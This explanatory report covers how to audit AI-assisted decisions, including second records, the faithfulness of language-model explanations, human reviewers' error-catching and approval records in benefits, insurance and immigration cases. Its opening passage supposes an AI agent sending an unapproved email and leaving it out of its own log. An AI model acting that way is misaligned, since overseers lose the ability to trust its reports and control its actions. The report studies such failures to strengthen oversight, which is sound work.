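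An auditor needs evidence independent of the agent's log to detect actions the log omits. Suppose the agent sends two emails in one month, both properly approved. In another month, it sends the same two and a third that nobody approved, which it leaves out of its log. The logs for the two months are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must give both months the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the month with three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the month with two. The auditor can therefore only answer "undecidable", however carefully they read the log and however well it is sealed.

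The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it. In the email case, the firm's IT department runs the mail gateway, so the gateway's log protects against a faulty agent or a careless team, but much less against a firm that wants to deceive. The proof also assumes that the agent's log may omit actions but contains no invented ones, whereas half of the false records in the hash-chain test contained inventions. Zhao has not tried the method on real records.

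An office that issues decisions often already has a second record of them. If the benefits office logs 597 refusals in a day and its printing contractor sends out 600 refusal letters, three refusals are missing from the log. The contractor doesn't need to know anything about AI. Its count is useful because the office can't send a letter without going through the contractor.

No second record can show what the approver understood. The confirmation in the chat window shows only that somebody using a particular account clicked a button. A grant shows that the account holder approved this recipient and attachment. Neither shows whether the approver opened the attachment or noticed that it was going to a newspaper rather than a client. An investigator can ask, but the answer will be a recollection, influenced by knowing what went wrong.

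### Reasons written by a language model

If an office files a language model's stated reasons as the record of why it made a recommendation, that record may be incomplete. The model generates the reasons token by token, as text that plausibly goes with the claim file and the recommendation, and nothing in this process guarantees that they include the details that determined the recommendation. Asking for the reasoning before the recommendation helps only partly. The model then draws on its written reasoning, but it still has the whole file as input, so a detail can affect the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the output.

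Some wrong reasons are easy to catch. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between possible answers to quiz questions and say what a rejected answer lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the information the model called missing was in the text it had been given. Anyone who compared the complaint with the text would have noticed the error.

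A reason that is true but did not decide the matter is harder to catch. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasons in *Biases in the Blind Spot* by giving seven models from 2025 pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one detail. They checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's written reasoning cited that detail as a reason.

On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only that one. Two versions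 of Google's Gemma 3 favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English, by 3.5 and 4.8 points, and their reasoning mostly didn't cite proficiency either.

A difference of 3.7 points amounts to roughly 90 approvals in 2,500, so religion made no difference to most applicants. Finding the effect took thousands of paired applications, and a reviewer with one file could not have found it. The language model that wrote the altered applications may sometimes have changed more than the intended detail. Another model checked whether the reasoning cited the detail, and it agreed with human judges on 84% of a sample. When it was wrong, it had usually reported a mention where the humans found none, so the study probably missed some hidden factors.

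These results don't make explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision on a similar case. The observers were five other models, which made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as heart disease and whether an employee would resign. It measured the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

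gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict correctly 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they have gained 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 30% of the possible gain. The actual figure ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests they contain some information about the model that outsiders lack. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction.

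The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can be right about the main factors in a decision and still omit a smaller one that matters in borderline cases. The office can reasonably keep the model's explanation as long as the record labels it as the model's output and includes the inputs a reviewer needs to test it in a replay.

### How record-keeping changes behaviour

People write part of the record too, and they know that others may use it to judge them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change positive. Twenty-two respondents said employees had changed their behaviour, in many cases by becoming more careful about documentation.

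Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. This can be difficult to see from outside, because people can appear to comply while making the records less useful. The paper suggests they might adjust the timing of entries, put events into favourable categories, or omit or falsify information. It does not count how often each of these happens, but one respondent described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

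A hash-chained log of every edit would expose that trick by recording both rounds of changes, but it wouldn't help detect a hurried refusal that a caseworker files under a category requiring no written reason. That entry is misleading from the start, and a supervisor could discover this only by comparing it with something the caseworker didn't write, such as the claimant's documents.

The survey can't show how common falsification is, because respondents came from one online recruitment platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and they were describing their colleagues' behaviour as well as their own. It also covered many kinds of systems besides those that give AI advice. Still, it would be surprising if benefits caseworkers were unaffected by pressures that people in so many other jobs reported.

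The use of records to assess staff is one likely source of pressure. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If the log that helps a claimant appeal is also used to rank caseworkers by speed, caseworkers have a reason to make their entries look good, which leaves the claimant with a less honest record.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

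A log detailed enough to show which pages a caseworker opened also records the caseworker's day minute by minute. Some respondents to the survey described colleagues who had become depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Chappidi and colleagues point out that people in low-paid or insecure work are most at risk from such surveillance. They suggest that organisations adopt policies limiting the use of these records for monitoring workers.

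Detailed records also reduce claimants' privacy. The record of the £900 claim includes a copy of the payroll data, so the claimant's earnings are now stored in two places. Using a language model makes this worse if the office stores the full prompt, which may contain a whole claim file with medical or family details irrelevant to the decision. Only 18% of respondents considered the reuse of recorded data a concern in their organisation.

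Organisations unsure what records they will need may collect as much as possible at first and plan to cut back later. This conflicts with three common principles of data protection. Purpose limitation means using records only for the purpose the organisation collected them for, so the benefits office could use page logs to investigate an appeal but not to set bonuses. Data minimisation means keeping only what that purpose requires, such as the four payments used in the calculation rather than the claimant's entire bank history. Storage limitation means deleting records once they are no longer needed, for instance when the time for appeals and audits has passed.

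A second record need not double the exposure of sensitive data. Zhao recommends including only the fields needed for the verdict and limiting who can access the record and how long it is kept. In the email case, the mail gateway logs a hash of each attachment instead of a copy. An auditor who has the document can calculate its hash and check it against the log to confirm that the agent sent that file. Hashing protects short, predictable data poorly. If the office stored only a hash of the claimant's monthly income, anyone with access could hash every amount up to £5,000 and see which one matched.

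Deleting too much data can also make a system harder to review. Chappidi and colleagues cite a police facial-recognition system that deleted the images of people it did not recognise. This protected those people's privacy but hindered attempts to assess whether the system was fair. Similarly, if the benefits office removed age and nationality from its records, its auditors could no longer compare error rates between groups. It could instead store those details separately from the case files and give only the auditors access.

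## How well people judge a recommendation before they act on it

A caseworker who can see what a recommendation was based on may still accept a wrong one. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations they identify as wrong. In the hypothetical benefits office, a full reconstruction has a catch rate of 60%. A real office has trouble measuring its catch rate because it doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. Researchers can measure catch rates by giving people cases with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong.

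### How often specialists accept wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

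All the participants could see the mammogram, so access to the evidence was not enough to protect them from bad advice. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to hospitals because the product was simulated.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system starts well and then gets worse. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

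The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. All of the AI's advice in the last block was wrong, so they clearly rejected a good deal of it. But they would have done better without any advice. Half of them classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly from block to block. In the first block, the AI was 90% accurate, and participants scored lower than that because they overruled some correct advice.

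Few participants noticed any change, even though in the last block the researchers had paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the system's reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the system" fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

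The participants could not examine a patient or read a medical history, either of which might have helped them. But they worked in quiet rooms with no other demands on their attention. A collapse from 90% to zero within 40 cases is also less subtle than most real faults, which would presumably be harder to notice.

Errors of this kind can occur even when advice improves results overall. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The staff first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI model that was accurate on about half the images. When the staff had no time limit, the advice reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

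The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one common form of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with advice, the participant switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, although the advice made the average estimate more accurate. Nobody repeated the task without advice, so some of these switches may have happened simply because people's estimates vary when they judge the same image twice.

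*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* had similarly mixed results. Junior physicians used written scan reports to classify deposits in neck arteries. With a language model's help, they made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88, but 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) changed from right to wrong. These errors typically involved ambiguous reports or borderline cases.

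The pathology study's 38 harmful changes amount to 7% of all the estimates made with advice. The rates of 4% and 7% can't be compared directly with the higher mammography results, because they are shares of all cases, including the many in which the advice was right. In the benefits office, where 1% of recommendations are wrong, caseworkers who accepted every recommendation would have an error rate of only 1% by this measure, even though they would catch none of the wrong ones.

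### Errors that people find and errors they miss

How often reviewers catch errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that was, "according to the AI", the company's emissions for a given year and category. The workers had to say whether the figure was correct, with the table and the rules for what counted as a valid figure on the same screen.

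Workers rejected 82% of suggested figures that contained a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column. They rejected 31% of figures whose only error was breaking a rule, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company or be in tonnes rather than a percentage. Workers could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table, but to catch the third they had to understand what the figure meant. For another table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

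The workers evidently did not slow down when a suggestion was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on screens with right ones.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, whether wrong or right, so their overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% compared with 66% for the others.

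Many offices have a similar arrangement, in which caseworkers can accept advice with a click but have to write a justification for rejecting it. This makes agreement the easier option. The office could ask for a short reason either way. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and a second group correct those the first rejects.

Fewer than half of the workers had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Among those who had, people sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows which errors people miss but not how many of those errors they would have made on their own.

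### Explanations that make checking easier

Most earlier experiments found that explaining an AI's recommendation did not make people reject more wrong advice, and some found that people accepted more of it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that those experiments used explanations that took about as much work to check as the task itself. For example, when someone has to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's argument may take as long as reading the passage, and many people then simply accept the AI's answer.

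In one experiment, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits a path led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the advice was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so people who saw it could check the advice by following the route, without solving the maze.

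The highlighted route made people less likely to accept wrong advice in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Writing out the same route in words ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, presumably because people had to trace every step. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any wrong advice.

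So an explanation helped when checking it was much easier than redoing the task. But the maze is a favourable case, because the wrong explanations always contained a visible flaw and anyone can recognise a wall. If a language model's reasons leave out the detail that determined the refusal, reading them carefully won't expose an error.

The claim with £900 of back pay shows how an office could use the idea. The explanation "Average income £1,910, limit £1,800" lets the caseworker check only the arithmetic. A more useful explanation would be "The claim fails only because of a £900 payment in February; without it the average is £1,610." The caseworker would then know which payment to examine and why it matters. Working that out from the payment list would take longer, and the caseworker would first have to suspect that the average was misleading.

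Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole based on short profiles. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and an explanation in the form of a chart showing the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Half the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

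Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy was about 60% in both cases. These averages imply that participants accepted roughly 49% of wrong recommendations without the charts and 47% with them.

This is compatible with the maze results. The researchers generated the charts at random, and a chart of the AI's general bias might make a reader warier but gives little help in checking whether the AI is wrong about a particular prisoner. The pathology experiment also displayed explanations, including the cells that the model had detected, and participants still gave up correct answers. That study had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether they helped.

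Daish and colleagues reported that decisions became fairer with the charts. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction, was 27 percentage points when people worked alone and 11 with the charts. But each participant made only eight decisions alone and 32 with the charts, and smaller samples produce bigger gaps by chance. A person who treated both groups alike and was right 60% of the time would have an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but this arithmetic suggests that chance could explain most or all of the improvement.

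### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's, in the hope that they will treat the advice as a second opinion instead of a starting point.

The favourable evidence comes from work on "cognitive forcing", meaning measures that make people think before they rely on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which such measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice but also less likely to accept right advice, which cancelled much of the benefit. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so an office that introduced such a measure might expect complaints from its staff.

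The heart-sound experiment directly tested the effect of deciding first. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, doctors who had answered before seeing the advice scored 52% after seeing it, while those who saw it from the start scored 65%. This gap is small, with only 24 people in each group and wide variation between individuals, and the groups did about equally well over the whole experiment. The results are too weak to conclude that deciding first does harm, but it did not protect these doctors from wrong advice in the last block.

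Participants' first answers were about as accurate as before, so many of them must have had the right answer and then abandoned it. They had also become less confident in those first answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

A record of doctors' first answers could still help a hospital notice when an AI becomes less accurate. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree on 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree on half, and if it falls to zero, on 80%. The doctor may attribute each disagreement to a difficult recording, but a hospital that compares many doctors' answers with the AI's would see the disagreement rate rise. Schlicker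 and colleagues likewise recommend that hospitals and providers monitor for malfunctions, since they are better placed to do so than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also removes much of the time saving that makes the advice attractive. A benefits caseworker with 4.2 minutes per claim can't work out an independent answer to each one. The office might reasonably require independent answers for a small sample of claims, where they would help measure the system. If it required them for every claim, caseworkers would do all the work of deciding and then see advice that could make their decisions worse.

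### When a check is worth its cost

Better explanations and better procedures both cost something, as does the reviewer's attention. Checking a recommendation pays when

error probability × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of checking

The left side is the average loss that one check prevents. In the benefits office, a full reconstruction prevents an error in 0.6% of cases (1% × 60%). At 25 minutes each, the office spends about 4,170 minutes (25 ÷ 0.006) for every error it prevents. The check is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from an error exceeds 4,170 minutes of work, or about ten working days for one caseworker.

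| Type of check | Time | Catch rate | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconstruction | 25 minutes | 60% | 4,170 minutes |
| Quick check, equally effective | 2 minutes | 60% | 333 minutes |
| Quick check, less effective | 2 minutes | 20% | 1,000 minutes |

A good explanation might cut a 25-minute check to two minutes, which would lower the threshold to 333 minutes, less than a working day. That assumes the quick check catches just as many errors, which the emissions experiment gives some reason to doubt. A quick look finds mainly the obvious errors. If it catches only 20% of all errors, the threshold is 1,000 minutes.

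The less effective check may still be the better choice. The full check takes 23 minutes longer than the quick one and raises the catch rate by 40 percentage points. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, the extra time is worthwhile only when an error would lose the office more than 23 ÷ (0.01 × 0.4), or 5,750 minutes. For losses between 1,000 and 5,750 minutes, the office does best with the two-minute check, even though it misses four out of five errors.

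The error probability matters just as much. If the office knew that one in ten claims with an unusual payment received the wrong recommendation, fully reconstructing those claims would save time on average as long as an error wasted more than about 417 minutes.

The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. If caseworkers reconstruct every case, catch 12 of the day's 20 errors and wrongly reject just 1% of the 1,980 correct recommendations, they will introduce about 20 new errors. The first block of the heart-sound experiment showed this on a small scale, as participants would have scored higher by following all the advice. When a system is usually right, the office has to subtract the harm of these mistaken rejections from the benefit of the check. The errors may also differ in seriousness, because paying an ineligible claimant is usually less harmful than refusing someone who needs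 the money for rent.

To express the claimant's loss in minutes, the office has to judge what that loss is worth. If staff time costs £20 an hour, 4,170 minutes comes to £1,390. A claimant wrongly refused £500 a month would lose more than that within three months, even without counting debt or eviction. If a successful appeal later restores the money, the office should count only the loss that an early check would have prevented, but it can't assume that everyone will appeal.

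### Who pays for the check and who pays for the error

The caseworker spends the 25 minutes, while the claimant bears most of the loss. A check can therefore benefit the two of them overall but leave the caseworker worse off.

Suppose a caseworker spends 30 minutes answering the complaint that follows a wrong refusal. Since a full reconstruction prevents an error in 0.6% of cases, it saves the caseworker an average of about 11 seconds per case. Even a two-minute check would take more time than it saved. If the office also judges staff by the number of cases they close, they have even less reason to check. A caseworker who accepts advice without checking it may be responding sensibly to these incentives, and a reminder to be vigilant will not change them.

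Some evidence suggests that people respond to a larger personal stake. In another of the maze experiments, 114 participants earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. They accepted wrong advice less often when the reward was 50 cents.

In the emissions experiment, by contrast, offering a bonus did not improve accuracy. The bonus was 75 pence for the most accurate 10% of workers, so most could expect to receive nothing however careful they were. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers may already have been trying their best. Nor would a bonus help workers apply a rule about emissions that they hadn't understood, though it can motivate people to follow a highlighted line through a maze.

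An office could instead set aside time for caseworkers to check recommendations, without counting it against their targets. It could also shift more of the loss from wrong decisions to the organisation, for example by charging the cost of successful appeals to the department that made the decision. None of these experiments tested either measure.

### What a reviewer needs to catch errors

To review advice usefully, a person needs evidence that does not depend on the system, an easy way to check the advice against that evidence, enough time, the competence to recognise an error and the authority to disagree. A serious shortage of any one of these can make the others useless.

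Without independent evidence, a reviewer can't tell wrong advice from right advice, and can catch errors only by rejecting recommendations at random. A caseworker who rejected one in ten would catch two of the office's 20 daily errors and overturn 198 correct recommendations. In the £900 claim, the payroll report is weak evidence because its wrong label also caused the system's error. The size of the payment might make a caseworker suspicious, but they would need a payslip or a call to the employer to establish that the money was back pay. The model's explanation can't replace that evidence because it comes from the system under review.

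Independent evidence helps people catch more wrong recommendations only if they consult it, so the time it takes to check matters. A caseworker might need a minute to read a payslip that is attached to the claim and open at the relevant line. If the caseworker has to write to the employer and wait a week, the payslip is effectively unavailable for most claims.

Time pressure makes people rely more on the advice. The pathology staff gave half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues calculated how much weight the AI's figure had in the final estimate, where 0 means that a participant ignored it and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one equally often in both conditions, 19 times out of 280. But in those cases, their final estimates were off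 by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is suggestive at best.

Extra time does little for a person who doesn't know what to look for. In the emissions experiment, time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower workers did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Workers most often missed the errors that required an understanding of the rules. Experience helped the radiologists and made the pathology staff less dependent on the AI, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Confidence was a poor sign of competence, since pathology staff who felt surer of their answers while using the AI tended to follow it more closely.

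Participants in all these experiments were free to disagree with the recommendation, and no manager reversed their answers afterwards. In an office, catching an error prevents a loss only if the rejection takes effect. If managers in the benefits office reversed half of all justified rejections, a 25-minute check would prevent half as many errors, and the threshold would double to about 8,330 minutes. If they reversed every one, as some Polish job centres effectively did by forbidding overrides, no amount of skill or evidence would make the check worth the time.

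## What approval records show about whether anyone reviewed

Two caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office each receive a recommendation to refuse a claim. One compares the payments with the claimant's payslips, finds nothing wrong with the recommendation and presses "accept". The other presses "accept" while talking to a colleague. Each record contains only a name, a time and the word "accepted". If both recommendations were right, the outcomes won't show which caseworker checked the claim either.

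A legal commentary published by Mondaq distinguishes the control promised in a policy, the mechanism meant to deliver it and the evidence that the mechanism worked. An approval record is meant to be evidence, but the commentary notes that it may not show what information the reviewer had, whether they evaluated the recommendation independently or why they accepted it.

To tell the two caseworkers apart, the office has to look at other signs, such as how long they took, what they opened, what they wrote, how often they rejected advice and whether other reviewers agreed with them. Each sign has innocent explanations, and staff can produce most of these signs without reviewing anything.

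### Employers who thought people were deciding

An organisation can be mistaken about whether its staff review AI advice. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who use such tools probably rely on automated decisions with no meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of the employers had thought their tools only supported decisions.

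The employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily and the regulator did not audit them, so the finding gives no reliable rate for employers in general. But it is a reason to distrust what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. Some 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight.

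The same assessment infers that fully automated decisions are uncommon in the UK, partly because many organisations classify their systems as decision support. The recruitment findings weaken that inference, because most of the employers apparently got that classification wrong.

Review can also cover only some of the people affected. When employers have human reviewers meaningfully involved in hiring, the ICO expects that involvement to extend to every candidate at a given stage. If a recruiter carefully reads the 50 applications that a tool ranks highest and never opens the other 450, the approval records for the 50 may look excellent, even though the tool alone has in effect rejected the rest.

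### Seconds per case

The recorded time a reviewer spent on a decision is most informative when it is close to zero. Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx to check whether the test or procedure on a claim is one the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off on the denial. PxDx works from a fixed list, but the doctor has the same role as someone reviewing AI advice.

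In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and former employees said the doctors never opened the files. The doctors signed denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

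Cigna said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It called the claim that doctors could reject requests without examining them "incorrect", but declined to provide details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, argued that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one would require many more doctors.

A very short review time can have an innocent explanation when one rule settles many cases. A doctor might spend a day studying whether a blood test is justified for a particular diagnosis, then apply the answer to a thousand claims in a minute. The doctor would have reviewed the rule, but couldn't have identified any patient whose circumstances made it wrong. ProPublica reports that many states' insurance laws and regulations require company doctors to review claims before the insurer rejects them on medical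 grounds, and regulators said this meant examining patient records.

Two Cigna members later sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". HealthLeaders reports that the complaint accuses doctors of rejecting claims in batches of hundreds or thousands, and that a US House committee also began investigating. The complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure and some of ProPublica's wording, so it is probably not independent confirmation of ProPublica's reporting.

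Longer times are harder to interpret. A benefits caseworker with 100 claims a day could match the office's average of 4.2 minutes by spending that long on every claim, or by accepting 90 in ten seconds each and spending about 40 minutes on each of the other ten. The second approach might be a good use of time if those ten were the doubtful claims. Because both approaches produce the same average, a supervisor needs the time for each claim to tell them apart.

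Even when records show how long a claim was open, that time includes interruptions, such as a caseworker answering the phone. If the office sets a minimum of two minutes per claim, staff can leave the page open for two minutes and then press "accept". Time spent reading also doesn't guarantee that people notice anything. In the emissions experiment, workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones.

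Cigna tracked how quickly its medical directors cleared PxDx cases, and the directors received the figures in a monthly spreadsheet. A supervisor could have seen from these figures that nobody was reading the files.

### Documents opened

A log of the pages a caseworker opened can rule out some kinds of review. If the system shows payslips only on a separate page and the caseworker never opened it, they didn't check the payslips there. They may still have read a paper copy, opened the file the day before or telephoned the employer. On a simple claim, the summary page may contain everything they need. A caseworker who knows that the office counts opened documents can also open each one without reading it.

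The evidence a reviewer should consult may also be in another system. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for enforcement steps. The tool applies fixed rules to case data, and a caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a campaign group's complaint about the tool, describes training materials that tell caseworkers to check two other Home Office databases before deciding. IPIC's log could not show whether they did. To find out, an investigator would have to match each acceptance with the access logs of those databases.

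The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about how much IPIC decides. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a freedom-of-information dispute, records the Home Office's position that the tool only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next. Privacy International replies that the tool recommends specific actions, including preparations to remove people from the UK, and that accepting a recommendation can lead to the action itself.

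### Written reasons

Officials who use IPIC must give a reason when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. According to Privacy International, this applies to every version of the tool. In cases about preparing someone's removal, officials have 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance. The group argues that these features push officials towards accepting. A statement it published on behalf of affected clients says that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons.

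The Home Office asks officials why they reject recommendations. This is sensible, since its training materials explain that the reasons help to identify faults in the rules or the data. But a faulty recommendation is probably more serious when an official accepts it, because nobody has stopped it.

Officials may leave even their rejections unexplained. In the removal cases, they choose a reason from a menu that includes "reason not listed", and further explanation is optional. A Home Office evaluation of IPIC found that users chose "reason not listed" disproportionately often and recommended changing the menu. It also noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier methods. Privacy International treats the increase as a sign of rubber-stamping, but better recommendations would also raise the rate, and it is hard to tell which happened without reasons for the acceptances.

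The Home Office said in evidence to the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting the tool's recommendations, encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and checks a random sample of data every year. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. That second step protects people only if whoever makes the entry looks at the case again. The ICO accepted the department's account that a person reviews the recommendations, but it did not assess the quality of the review because it was deciding only what the Home Office had to disclose. Privacy International later filed a complaint asking the regulator to investigate the quality of the review.

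The regulator's advice could produce a similar imbalance if an organisation followed only part of it. The ICO's guidance *Human review* tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. Further down, it asks them to log review decisions more generally, including what the reviewer considered. Only the broader log would record why a reviewer accepted an AI decision.

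As in the £900 claim, a written reason is better evidence of review when it adds something to the system's output, especially something a supervisor can check. Its length doesn't prove whether staff considered the decision. Some claims need only a few words, and staff can produce a long reason by pasting in a standard paragraph or asking a language model for a detailed justification of a decision they haven't considered.

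Sometimes the system supplies the reason for a decision. Another Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), recommended whether people released on immigration bail with a GPS ankle tag should keep it or move to a handheld tracker. It also filled in parts of the review form. According to Privacy International, its standard text included a statement that the tool had already considered whether the monitoring was proportionate. A later reviewer could read that statement in a signed form and conclude that the official had assessed proportionality when nobody had.

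### How often people reject the advice

The override rate is the share of recommendations that decision-makers reject or change. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a person has no evident effect on a system's decisions, the phrase "human in the loop" probably serves to make the system look good. The paper proposes surveys of how often people override AI and how often they go along with it.

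Reviews using the EMRT give a partial measure of how often officials overrode a tool in a public service. The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews of GPS monitoring between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when it says it used the tool in all cases. Officials ended the monitoring altogether in 0.9% of reviews, or about 16. The tool could not recommend this, so each of those decisions went beyond the options it offered. The figure leaves out any cases in which officials overruled the tool's choice between an ankle tag and a handheld device, so the full override rate may have been higher.

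The 0.9% that Privacy International cites as evidence of defective oversight doesn't establish it alone, because monitoring may have been justified in most of the cases. The group's evidence about the procedure is more persuasive. The tool generated no form for ending the monitoring, and its "harm score" set a minimum period on an ankle tag that caseworkers had no authority to shorten. The Home Office said it stopped using the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it improved efficiency, but Privacy International points to a letter from May 2024 that still mentions an automated recommendation.

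An office should expect a low override rate when the advice is nearly always right. In the benefits office, 20 of the 2,000 daily recommendations are wrong, so perfect reviewers would reject 1%. Reviewers who rejected 1% of recommendations at random would have the same override rate.

| How the caseworkers review | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
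|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Reject only the wrong ones | 20 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Reject 1% at random | 0.2 | 19.8 | 1% | 39.6 |

With the random reviewers, the office makes almost twice as many wrong decisions as it would with no reviewers. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the random reviewers from the perfect ones. If the manager demanded a rate of at least 1%, staff could meet it by rejecting every hundredth claim. The Home Office is right not to set targets for rejections, though pressure to clear a backlog can still encourage acceptance.

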